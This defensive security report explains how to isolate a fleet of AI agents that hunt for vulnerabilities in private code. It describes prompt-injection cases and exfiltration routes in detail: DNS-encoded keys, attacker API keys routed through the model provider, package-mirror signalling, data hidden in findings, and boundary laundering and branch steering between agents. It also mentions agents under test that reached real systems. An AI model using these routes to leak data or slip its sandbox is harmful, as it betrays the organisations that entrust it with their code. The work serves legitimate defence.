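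A symbol index, which records where each function and variable name appears, is a compromise. Cloudflare uses one together with a dependency graph, which maps repositories to the libraries they use. An index service could answer a narrow query, such as which programs call a particular function, with a list of files and line numbers. It should reject free-text searches, because an agent that can search every repository for "password" can in practice read much of the code.

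Suppose a validator confirms a flaw in a library that 40 other repositories use. The harness uses the index to find which of them call the flawed function, and the broker obtains a separate token for each one. Each tracer can open only two repositories, the library and one calling program. If all 40 call the function, an attacker would have to steer all 40 tracers to leak all 41 repositories.

| Design | What a steered worker could leak | What the search could miss |
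|---|---|---|
| All the code in one workspace | Any file in the estate, including live credentials | Mainly what the model overlooks |
| Index that workers can query | Function names and connections between programs | Connections that don't involve a function call |
| Index that only the harness can query | The library, one calling program and a description of the flaw | Connections that don't involve a function call, and leads the fixed queries don't cover |

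An index still leaks useful information. An attacker can learn where to look from a function name such as `skip_login_for_internal`, and a worker with unlimited queries could gradually map all the repositories. If workers can query the index at all, the service should cap the number of queries and answer only those about functions in the worker's own repository.

Having the harness make the queries prevents this mapping, but the harness then sends details of an unfixed flaw to 40 workers. Hostile text in one of the calling programs could make its tracer copy those details into a report that another team can read. The tracer needs to know the function and the dangerous kind of input, but rarely needs the proof of concept.

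The index can also carry an attack, because whoever writes the code chooses the function names. A long name could contain an instruction, so the service should limit the length of names or replace them with numbers. Building an accurate index may require compiling the code, which runs the repository's own build scripts. The operator should build each repository's part of the index in a separate sandbox and combine only the results.

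Some flaws can't be found from an index of function names. In the earlier example, an attacker reaches a payroll service through a public tool in the same part of the network, and the two programs needn't share any code. Finding this requires information about the network, or a worker that can read both repositories. The operator could let a person approve such a worker for a named pair or small group of repositories. This would miss flaws in combinations nobody thought to examine, but that seems acceptable if it keeps the worker out of all the other repositories.

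Similarly, the agent that judges whether a bug matters in production could ask a narrower service fixed questions, such as who owns a program and whether it accepts traffic from the internet, instead of searching the wiki and tickets freely. The agent would lose some context, such as a comment in an old ticket explaining why a dangerous-looking setting is safe, so more findings might need a human decision.

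### Removing secrets before the scan

A token for one repository gives much wider access if that repository contains a powerful key, as in the CISA leak. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain further access.

The best remedy is to find and cancel working credentials before the fleet starts. A conventional scanner can search every repository and its history, and the teams responsible can replace the credentials it finds. This also protects against employees and intruders who read the code without using the fleet. But replacing a credential can break the systems that depend on it, and there may not be time to do this before an urgent review.

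In the meantime, the fetcher can remove known secrets from each snapshot. It replaces a key with a label such as `REMOVED_CLOUD_KEY_3`, so the worker can still report that someone wrote a key into the code. The fetcher should use the same label wherever the same key appears, so the worker can notice reuse. The number should be random, because if the fetcher calculated it from the secret, an attacker could test guesses at a weak password until one produced the same number.

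This approach has two drawbacks. A program may not start if its password has the wrong format, which would prevent the worker from testing its exploit. The fetcher may therefore have to insert realistic dummy values. Scanners also sometimes flag ordinary data as secret, and if the fetcher then changes a constant used in encryption, it may hide a flaw or create a false one.

Scanners will miss some secrets. A password made from a service's name doesn't look like a random key, and scanners may not recognise new formats. For example, GitHub warns that software that expects its installation tokens to be exactly 40 characters long may not handle the new ones, and a scanner that relies on that length could miss them.

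Even imperfect cleaning helps much more when each worker has narrow access. If cleaning removes the live credentials from 80% of the repositories that have them, the expected number of repositories that still contain one falls from 68 to about 14. A worker assigned one repository at random then has a 0.4% chance of finding a live credential, but an agent with access to every repository is still almost certain to find at least one.

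### Separate pools for sensitive repositories

The broker can request a token for any repository its App covers, so someone who takes over the broker can reach all of those repositories, however narrow the individual tokens are. An operator can reduce this risk by dividing the repositories into pools, each with its own App, key, broker and machines. GitHub won't issue a token for a repository outside the App's installation, so one pool's broker can't open another pool's code.

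Each pool needs its own App because an App's private key works for all of its installations, as CodeRabbit's did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains.

Alberta could create a pool for each of its 27 ministries, with an average of 126 repositories. An attacker who took over one broker could then reach about 96% fewer repositories than with a single broker for the whole estate. But a small team might manage 27 keys and 27 sets of permissions badly. Two pools would be easier to manage, with one reserved for the most sensitive repositories.

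The operator should choose repositories for the sensitive pool by what someone could do after reading them. Login systems, deployment code and the fleet's own harness belong there, even if they seem less sensitive than tax or health software. If the pool has only 100 repositories, a person can also approve each scan, which would be impractical for 3,400.

A flaw in one pool's code will sometimes affect code in the other. If a library in the ordinary pool has a flaw, the harness can send a short description of it to the sensitive pool and start a tracer there. The result should stay in the sensitive pool, so that a worker in the ordinary pool never learns which login or deployment systems an attacker could reach through the library.

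## Isolating the agents and restricting outbound traffic

A token for one repository limits what a worker can read, but it doesn't stop the worker from passing on what it has read. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on private data and the program's owner wants it to leak that data. Confinement means running the program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer. A fleet's operator chooses its own agents but needs the same protection, because hostile text can make an agent leak data partway through a task.

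A program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson divides the ways out into three groups:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and someone else can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the service, because the amount charged can encode data.
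- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program could slow the computer down in a pattern that another program measures.

Lampson requires every program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. In a fleet, this covers the service that forwards requests to the model, the store that supplies software packages and the index of function names. The simplest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program, but Lampson considers this impractical. A worker, for instance, has to call a model and return its findings.

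Lampson also requires a confined program to retain no information between calls, which is a good reason to destroy each worker's workspace after its task. The fleet still retains information between tasks, because Cloudflare's database and architecture documents carry text from one worker to the next.

### Private data, hostile text and a way out

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal private data through an agent that has access to it, reads text an attacker may have written, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

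In 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the combination on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, a case Willison describes in his posts tagged *lethal-trifecta*. A web page offering an integration guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. These instructions led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser.

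Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in one session. Meta also widens the third condition to include changing anything, such as deleting a file or making a payment, because an attacker can do harm without taking data out.

A fleet that reviews private code necessarily handles both private data and text of uncertain origin. The British hackathons largely avoided private data by starting with public repositories. Meta suggests keeping text of uncertain origin away from an internal coding agent by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. This would work badly for a code review fleet, because the filter would exclude outside libraries and contractors' code, which are among the code most worth checking. It also wouldn't block malicious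 text from an insider or a stolen account.

So hunters must not be able to communicate with the outside. They still need to change things when they compile programs and run exploits, but they can do this on a machine that the harness later destroys. Nothing they do there should alter a real repository or service.

Meta allows an agent to meet all three conditions if a person approves its actions. However, it admits that this suits background processes poorly, and a fleet working overnight is a background process. Meta also allows an agent to use the internet first if it permanently loses the connection before it opens private data. A fleet could download compilers and public vulnerability reports this way before it receives the code it will review.

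Some detectors are advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. He notes that when researchers report a leak of this kind, vendors usually fix it by blocking the route the data took. GitHub did this when it disabled images in Copilot Chat. An operator can block such routes before anyone finds a leak.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Blocking network access doesn't help if hostile code can take over the machine that enforces the block. Programs on a computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and use system calls to have it open files or make network connections. A flaw in the kernel can let a program take control of the whole machine.

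A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network, but the programs still use the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, under a hypervisor. gVisor, an open-source sandbox, intercepts a program's system calls and handles them with a replacement kernel that runs as an ordinary program with few permissions.

| Sandbox | What an escape requires | Main cost |
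|---|---|---|
| Container | One usable flaw in the host's kernel | Someone has to tune the filters to each program for them to be worth much |
| gVisor | A flaw in gVisor's kernel and another in the host's, which share no code | Programs can't use features that gVisor lacks, and some run more slowly |
| Virtual machine | A flaw in the hypervisor or the programs that simulate hardware | Each machine reserves memory and has to start a full kernel |

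The comparison comes from gVisor's developers, who favour their own design and describe the drawbacks without figures. Their introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation makes a system more secure, because the code for simulated devices can be more complex than a system call and have flaws of its own. Small virtual machines reduce this problem by leaving out most simulated devices, which also makes them start faster.

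Containers share the host's kernel, which is a bigger risk for a fleet of agents than for most users. An engineer can work out which system calls one web server needs and block the rest. But hunter agents build and attack programs of every kind, so a filter that allowed all the system calls those programs need would leave most of the kernel exposed.

gVisor's gaps are awkward for a different reason. A proof of concept may fail because gVisor lacks some feature of Linux, and a validator could then reject a real flaw. Some tests need a different operating system altogether. One entry on Cloudflare's wishlist asked for a virtual machine running FreeBSD.

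Virtual machines are probably the best default for workers that run code. A virtual machine that takes ten seconds to start adds only about 0.1% to a three-hour scan. Memory is a larger overhead, since 200 workers at 2 GB each would need 400 GB, but a few large servers could supply that. Workers that only read code and write text can use lighter isolation.

A sandbox does not protect what its operator puts inside it. gVisor's developers warn that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program gets everything the sandbox may reach, and that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". For example, a convenience command for trying out gVisor gives the sandbox read access to every file on the host. If an engineer built a prototype fleet around this command, code in a hostile repository could read the fleet's keys.

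Hardware side channels let one program extract another's secrets from the behaviour of a processor they share. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine reliably stops this, but an operator can limit the risk by keeping the most sensitive repositories on separate physical machines.

### Running exploits inside Docker

In Cloudflare's fleet, a feature that improves the results can also weaken the isolation. The hunters' sandbox improved the fleet's findings more than any other feature. It uses `unshare`, a Linux tool that gives a program a separate view of the machine, much as a container does.

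Many teams would run the harness itself in Docker, a program for managing containers. Cloudflare says the inner sandbox won't start there unless they turn off two of Docker's protections: seccomp, which filters the system calls a program may make, and AppArmor, which restricts the files and functions it may use. Cloudflare presents this as a one-line fix that saves a day of confusion.

The fix adds an inner sandbox but removes much of the outer container's protection. `unshare` gives processes a separate view of the machine but doesn't filter system calls, so exploit code in the inner sandbox can now try almost any call on the host's kernel. If it escapes to the outer container, it may also reach the harness's database and model key there. This makes the fix a poor choice for a system built to run attack code that a model has just written.

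Cloudflare describes the work as an isolated experiment and doesn't say that its own fleet runs this way. An operator can also avoid the trade-off by putting each repository in its own virtual machine, with the harness outside. Docker's protections can then be off inside that machine, because the exposed kernel is the virtual machine's, not the host's. Code that escapes the inner sandbox still reaches other hunters on the same repository and could tamper with their results, so the most sensitive scans should have a virtual machine for each task.

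Cloudflare also mentions that the inner sandbox fails silently when Docker blocks it. A harness might then run the exploit without a sandbox, so it should continue only after confirming that the sandbox is working. CodeRabbit added a similar check after the attack on RuboCop.

### Closing the network

Egress is any traffic that leaves the sandbox where the agents run. The safest design blocks all of it by default and opens a few routes for named purposes. The controls belong outside the sandbox, where code running in it can't change them.

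Operators often forget to restrict the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. If a worker can't connect to the internet but can still look up names, hostile text can cause it to look up a name that consists of a stolen key followed by the attacker's domain. The organisation's DNS server passes the query on, and it eventually reaches the attacker's server, which records the name. A single lookup is enough, because one part of a DNS name can hold 63 characters and a 256-bit key fits in 52 letters and digits. Workers should be able to look up only a short list of internal names, and the server that answers them shouldn't forward anything else.

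The second route is the connection to the model. An attacker can have an account with the same model provider, and a firewall rule that permits traffic to the provider's address would permit traffic to that account too. A hostile file could contain the attacker's API key and tell the worker to use it to upload the source code.

A gateway, a small service between the workers and the provider, prevents this by removing any key the worker supplies and adding the fleet's own. It also fixes the destination, so a hostile settings file can't redirect requests to another server, which was possible through one of the Claude Code flaws that Check Point found. The gateway should reject requests for optional features that the fleet doesn't need. For example, some providers can run a web search for the model on their own servers, which would give a worker a way onto the internet that its own firewall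 can't detect.

Some designs remove even this route. The program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, sends in one command at a time and reads the result, so the sandbox needs no network connection. A fleet built on an existing coding agent designed to run beside the code may still need the gateway.

Cloudflare recommends a gateway for model traffic too, with approved MCP servers and logs of what agents do. Cloudflare found its own gateway more useful for seeing what its engineers were building than for blocking their work. A fleet has fewer legitimate uses for the gateway than a whole company does, so its operator can write strict rules from the start.

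The third route is for software packages, because most programs won't compile without outside libraries. An internal mirror, a store of copies, can supply them. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet on request, which would reopen the channel. An attacker could publish two packages and learn one bit of a secret by seeing which one the mirror downloads. A person or a separate program should therefore add packages in advance, and the mirror should refuse requests for anything else.

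Holding new versions back for a week would also have kept out the infected copies of Trivy, provided the mirror stored the files and not just their version labels. The hold delays security fixes too, so the operator needs a way to let urgent ones through.

Workers also shouldn't be able to connect to each other or to the cloud metadata service. Cloud machines can often collect credentials from this service at a fixed local address.

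An operator should test the isolation from the inside before each scan, because a diagram of the design proves little about the running system. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several cases in which agents under test reached real organisations' systems, in some cases because someone had misconfigured the test. A plain script in a fresh sandbox can try to connect to an outside address, look up an outside domain name, contact the metadata service and reach a neighbouring worker. If any attempt succeeds, the scan shouldn't start.

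### How much a finding can carry

A worker without a network connection still has to report its findings, so they are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. Lampson's example is the bill for a service, and he suggests restricting the bill's form until it can carry only "a few bits or tens of bits". An operator can restrict the form of a finding in the same way.

Suppose a record contains only a file, a line number and a type of weakness. With 4,096 files, 4,096 possible lines in each and 256 types, the number of different records is

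4,096 × 4,096 × 256 = 2¹² × 2¹² × 2⁸ = 2³².

Each record can therefore carry 32 bits. A worker can leak a 256-bit key by splitting it into eight pieces and inventing a finding for each. If the record has a free-text field, a worker using only 64 different characters can encode 6 bits in each character. The whole key fits in 43 characters, which is shorter than most sentences.

| What the worker may return | Capacity | Needed for a 256-bit key |
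|---|---|---|
| Free text | 6 bits a character | 43 characters |
| File, line and type | 32 bits a record | 8 records |
| The same, for a repository of 30,000 lines, with only real lines allowed | About 23 bits a record | 12 records |
| A yes or no | 1 bit | 256 answers |

The third row assumes that the harness rejects any record citing a line that doesn't exist, which leaves only 30,000 × 256 possible records for a repository of 30,000 lines. Sorting the records also helps a little, because it removes any information the worker encoded in their order. In the 32-bit case, eight sorted records carry about 241 bits rather than 256, so the worker needs a ninth.

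Narrow records protect source code much better than they protect keys. At 35 characters a line, 30,000 lines of code are about 8.4 million bits, which would take more than 260,000 records to send uncompressed. Nobody would overlook that many findings from one repository. But a normal run of 100 findings could carry 12 keys. A validator would probably reject most invented findings, and the attacker would also need to be able to read the records, but removing live keys before the scan still protects them better.

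Developers need more than a line number, which limits how narrow the records can be. Cloudflare's hunters supply patches and proofs of concept, which have plenty of room for hidden data. Their reports follow a fixed format, which Cloudflare describes as "queryable data, not free-form prose", but a fixed format doesn't limit how much data a report can hide if some fields hold whole programs.

An operator can send the short record to general systems such as ticket queues and dashboards, and the full evidence only to people who already have permission to read the repository. The program that displays the evidence should show it as plain text, without clickable links or loaded images, because following a link or loading an image could send data out from the reader's computer.

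The wishlist needs similar treatment. Cloudflare calls it the main way its agents communicate with staff, and the entries are free text. A menu of common requests, such as a compiler version or a type of virtual machine, would cover much of the demand and give agents far less room to write a message. Agents could still file unusual requests, which a person with access to that repository would read.

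Smaller channels for leaking data will remain. A hostile worker could encode data by varying how much it uses the model, and a dashboard that shows the cost of each scan would reveal the pattern to anyone in the company, much like the bill in Lampson's example. Lampson suggests limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative to closing them. Rounding the displayed costs would limit how much data a worker could leak through the dashboard.

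### Keeping hostile text from choosing actions

The controls so far assume that hostile text has already taken over a worker. Another approach is to arrange the agents so that such text can't determine what the system does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

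"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six patterns, of which map-reduce suits a fleet best. A separate agent processes each untrusted document and returns an answer in a form too restricted to hold an instruction, such as a number. Ordinary code or a second agent then combines the answers. A malicious document can make its own agent return a false answer but can't affect how the system treats the other documents. A harness that gives each repository to its own worker and accepts only records in a similarly restricted format is close to this pattern.

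A stricter pattern uses two models. The privileged model plans and has tools but never sees untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how it tracks data. If an operator asked such a system to check a login service for flaws and send the result to its owner, it would work roughly like this:

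1. The privileged model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the code. It writes a short program that fetches the code, has it examined and sends the answer to the owner.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program. When the program reaches the examination, the interpreter passes the code to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
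4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It could refuse, for example, to send text derived from a private repository to anyone who can't read that repository.

A hostile comment in the login service's code can alter the answer, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

#### What happens between agents

Protecting each agent in a fleet doesn't protect the fleet as a whole. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email those details to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages.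 That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned both the message to Julie and the email to the outside address.

Every agent had worked as designed, but text that was untrusted in one agent became a trusted instruction in the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They argue that any system with an untrusted source has this weakness if its agents can freely pass tool results to each other.

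Cloudflare's recon and feedback agents pass text to its hunters in much the same way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use two separate channels between agents to fix the problem. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything in it that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which is hidden from the receiving agent's planner. On a benchmark with 949 attack attempts per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two channels.

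Those averages combine models with very different results. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the attacks and GPT-5.5 followed none. The attacks also weren't adapted to the defence. A better reason to trust the two channels than these results is that ordinary code enforces them, so rewording an attack doesn't get it into the instruction channel.

A fleet couldn't apply this rule exactly, because a hunter's task has to depend on what recon found. The nearest equivalent is for recon to fill in the same kind of form that agents use to request new tasks, and for the harness to write the hunter's instruction from a fixed template. The hunter can read recon's longer notes as data. Its model may still follow an instruction in them, but the sandbox limits what the hunter can then do.

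#### The cost in usefulness

Planning without seeing the data makes agents less capable. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

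*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports better results, with CaMeL stopping nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark at comparable task performance. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A typical AgentDojo plan uses about five tool calls, so a model can write it without looking at the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, about half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that never ran, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

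Code review is probably among the tasks that these restrictions hinder most, because a hunter decides which file to open next from what it has just read and learns how to build a program from the program's own documentation. None of these studies tested code review, so the actual loss is unknown. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do consider an agent that writes software. In their safest design, a quarantined model reduces outside code to a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, and the main agent sees only the list. That could work for an agent learning to use a library, but a hunter given only the list couldn't find a flaw inside a function.

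A fleet can still apply the idea between stages rather than within them. Ordinary code in the harness fixes the order of the stages, where results go and which repositories each task may open. Within a stage, a hunter reads freely and chooses its own next step, but it runs in a sandbox with no outbound network access. The operator keeps most of the model's skill at finding flaws but loses some flexibility between stages, such as letting a hunter write instructions for other hunters.

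This arrangement doesn't stop an attacker from using hostile text to hide a flaw. Foerster and colleagues call the general problem branch steering. An attacker who can't add a step to a plan may still influence which existing branch the system takes. In their tests, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led an agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the plan already included a step for dismissing such notices. Every review plan includes a branch for code with no flaws, so an attacker who wants to protect a backdoor only needs to get the reviewer to take that branch.

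## Protecting the findings and the transcripts

Findings have to leave the sandbox so that someone can fix the flaws. In the findings store, they can be more dangerous than the code they came from. A thief who steals code still has to search it for flaws, but the store already lists them, with most false alarms removed and often with a working exploit for each flaw. According to Anthropic, a "red team" agent in Alberta also maps how an attacker might exploit a flaw, and another agent names the exact files to fix.

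Cloudflare's figures from June 2026 show how much sorting a store of findings can require. Its discovery harness produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841, across 145 repositories. Agents then merged 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository. That left 7,245 for engineers to act on, or about 50 per repository. Cloudflare says the findings came from a "ring-fenced" research experiment and do not represent active, unpatched vulnerabilities in its production environment.

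The severity ratings in a findings store aren't fully reliable. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) reports that in scans at Okta, a company that makes login software, models regularly overrated flaws, for example by assuming that code was exposed to the internet when it wasn't. An operator should protect every finding, whatever its rating. Cloudflare found that Mythos could combine several low-severity bugs into one severe exploit, and a thief with the whole list could try the same.

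### Thefts from Mozilla and F5

Attackers were stealing lists of unfixed flaws long before AI agents began compiling such lists. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks bugs in Bugzilla and restricts access to the security reports. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) explains how an intruder got into a privileged account, apparently because its owner had reused the password on another site that was breached. The intruder had access for about a year, possibly two.

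The intruder opened 185 restricted reports, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those in the released browser. Mozilla believes the intruder used one of the other ten to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. On the blog bholley, a Mozilla engineer adds that the intruder searched specifically for confused-deputy bugs.

F5, which makes networking and security products, had a similar list stolen in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025), hackers working for a state took some of its source code and information about flaws it was still working on. The files came from the engineers' knowledge-management platforms as well as the development environment, so protecting a bug tracker alone might not have been enough. F5 said that, as far as it knew, none of the undisclosed flaws were critical and none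 had been used in attacks.

Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) dates the discovery of the breach to 9 August. F5 announced the theft and urged customers to install new updates on 15 October, 67 days later. An operator whose findings store was stolen would also have to fix the open flaws before the thief used them, which would take longer if there were many.

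### Measuring exposure in finding-days

A finding is useful to a thief from the day the fleet records it until its fix reaches production. An operator can measure this exposure in finding-days by adding up the days each finding stays open. If a theft is equally likely on any day, the expected number of usable flaws stolen is proportional to this total.

Cloudflare's benchmark repository has 80 bugs. Its teams fix the 10 most urgent in 5 days and the other 70 over 15 to 20 days. Taking 17.5 days for each of the 70, the exposure is

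(10 × 5) + (70 × 17.5) = 1,275 finding-days,

or an average of about 16 days a bug. This may be too high, because Cloudflare releases the 70 fixes gradually. If it spread them evenly over 17.5 days, the total would be about 660.

By Little's law, the average number of open findings equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay open. Scanning ten such repositories a week produces 800 findings, or about 114 a day. If each stays open for 16 days, about 1,800 are open at any time.

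The law gives a stable number only if teams fix findings as fast as they arrive. If the teams could fix only 500 of those 800 findings a week, the backlog would grow by 300 a week and reach 3,900 after three months.

Anthropic has disclosed flaws that its models found in open-source software faster than maintainers are known to have patched them. According to company figures recorded by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers by 22 May, and 97 had patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The number without a known patch therefore rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460, though maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. An organisation that repairs its own code can probably move faster than volunteers who maintain a free library.

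Finding-days don't show which flaw an attacker will use. Three of Mozilla's ten open bugs stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days after the intruder read them, and they account for at least three-quarters of the total finding-days. But the bug Mozilla knows was exploited was open for less than 36 days.

### Pacing the scan to repairs

A fleet should generally scan no faster than teams can repair what it finds. The harness could enforce this by starting on the next repository only when the number of open findings falls below a limit. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can absorb. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

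The objection to pacing is that it shortens the time a flaw spends on the list but not in the code. While the fleet waits, an attacker may find the flaw first. Suppose an organisation has 100 repositories like Cloudflare's benchmark, with 8,000 bugs in total, and can repair 800 a week.

| | Scan all 100 at once | Scan ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in the findings store | About 280,000 finding-days | About 127,500 finding-days |
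| Average time before the fleet finds a severe flaw | Almost none | About 4.5 weeks |

Scanning everything at once more than doubles the exposure from a theft, but the teams could then repair the 1,000 most urgent flaws first, in about nine days. If the fleet scanned ten repositories a week instead, many of those flaws would remain undiscovered for more than a month.

The better choice depends on whether an attacker is more likely to steal the store or to find the flaws independently. If the code is public, or intruders have already copied it, the organisation should scan immediately. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence that other people find the same flaws. However, the 18 cases don't show that any attacker found them, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells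 information about vulnerabilities.

For most private codebases, a reasonable compromise is to search everything quickly for severe flaws that outsiders can reach, then pace the deeper scans. The fleet could also delay writing proofs of concept for less urgent candidates until the responsible team is ready to fix them. A thief would then get a much noisier list, since only 58% of Cloudflare's raw candidates survived validation, but the operator would be less sure which candidates were urgent. Flaws that attackers are already using should get priority, as they do under Anthropic's policy.

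An operator can also make a finding less useful to an attacker before the code is fixed. *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* (Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues) describes a service, sold by Cloudflare, that proposes a firewall rule to block requests that could reach the flaw while engineers review the patch. Such a rule specifies details like the path that leads to the vulnerable code, so anyone who can read the firewall's settings learns where to look. The operator should restrict access to these rules as it does to the findings.

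### Controls on the findings store

Each team should see findings only for the repositories it owns, and only a small triage group should see findings from several teams. After its breach, Mozilla (2015) reduced the number of privileged users and limited what each could do. Some of the findings that Cloudflare set aside had been filed against the wrong repository, so a rule that automatically granted access by repository would sometimes show a flaw to the wrong team. A triager should confirm the owner before anyone outside the triage group gets access.

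Encrypting each repository's findings with a different key limits what an intruder can read from a stolen copy of the store. A key service would use each key only for people on that repository's access list. At Cloudflare's average per repository, one stolen key would open about 50 actionable findings instead of 7,245. Encryption wouldn't stop an intruder who uses the account of someone with access, as happened at Mozilla.

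Separate keys also make it harder to find duplicates across repositories. In Cloudflare's system, ordinary code first builds a short list of similar findings from details such as file and function names, and an agent then reads only that list. An operator could run the first step in a restricted service and give the agent only the listed records.

Most people who handle a finding don't need its exploit, so proofs of concept should be in a separate store with a shorter access list. Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws separates information even more strictly. According to *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), the ledger shows only a date and a hash until the company notifies a maintainer. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint calculated from a record, which lets anyone check later that the record hasn't changed. Even the record behind the hash contains only a fingerprint of the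 proof of concept.

A fleet could use hashes in the same way on a dashboard for managers who only need to count findings. But hashes of very short records are unsafe. In the earlier example of 2³² possible records, at a million guesses a second, someone with the code could calculate every hash and check for a match in about 72 minutes. Adding a long, secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

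Storing exploits separately from the bug descriptions mainly delays a thief, who can probably recreate an exploit from a detailed description using a capable model. Cloudflare found that Mythos could turn a suspected flaw into a working proof without help, while other models often described the bug well but didn't finish the exploit.

The operator should delete the exploit and most of the description once the fix is running everywhere. Merging the fix into the main code isn't enough, because older copies may still be running. Backups may keep deleted findings for months, but if each finding has its own encryption key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable. The operator can keep a short fingerprint to recognise the bug if a later scan finds it again. Deletion does remove details that could guide new searches. Okta, for example, gave its models hints about previous vulnerabilities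 for this purpose.

Nobody should be able to export the whole list. If each account can open 20 findings a day, copying 1,800 takes 90 days, which gives the operator time to notice. But a daily limit wouldn't stop a patient thief. If Mozilla's intruder had access for about a year, 185 reports is about one every two days. Limiting each account to one team's findings protects better against that kind of attacker.

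The same information also leaves the store through ordinary work. Cloudflare's system opens a pull request with each proposed fix, and its proofs of concept are tests. If the pull request includes the test, everyone who can read the repository can see how to trigger the flaw before the fix ships. A severe flaw therefore needs a private copy of the repository where a few people can prepare the fix.

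### Transcripts and other working documents

A transcript records what a worker read, wrote and ran, so it can contain large parts of a repository, passwords that a command printed, and exploits that almost worked. If the harness has saved the transcript outside the worker's workspace, destroying the workspace doesn't delete it.

Keeping transcripts can be useful. Okta scanned hundreds of repositories and saved every agent's session, so an expert who noticed something interesting could load that session into Claude Code or Codex and direct the model from that point. Guillardoy and Nickels say this was very valuable and also let them check what had happened during a scan. They don't compare these scans with ones where sessions weren't saved, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

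If an expert can resume an agent's session from its transcript, a thief who steals the transcript could too, perhaps from just after the agent found a promising flaw. Resuming a session can also be dangerous for the expert, because it feeds any hostile text in the session to a model again, and on an engineer's laptop that model may have the engineer's permissions. Experts should reopen sessions only in a sandbox like the one the original agent used.

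Okta kept only the information it needed to reconstruct each session. An operator can also reduce what enters the transcript. Cloudflare's service for customers removes context that an investigation doesn't need and applies the customer's required redactions to the rest before sending it to the model. Whatever the harness removes also stays out of any copies the model provider keeps.

A fleet produces several other documents that reproduce the code or describe its weaknesses. The retention periods below are suggestions that an operator would need to adapt.

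| Document | What it reveals | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Source code, command output and attempted exploits | After the fix ships, or after a month if it led to no finding |
| Architecture document | Build commands, entry points, trust boundaries and likely places to attack | When the scan of that repository ends |
| Symbol index | Function names and connections between repositories | When a new index replaces it |
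| Agents' shared memory | Findings, notes on coverage and instructions for later tasks | When the scan ends and the findings are in the store |

Access to each document should match access to the code it describes. A document that covers several repositories should be open only to people who can read all of them. Cloudflare's discovery harness keeps its shared memory in SQLite, which stores each database in a single file and has no user accounts. This may be fine in an isolated experiment, but anyone who copies the file gets the records of every repository in it.

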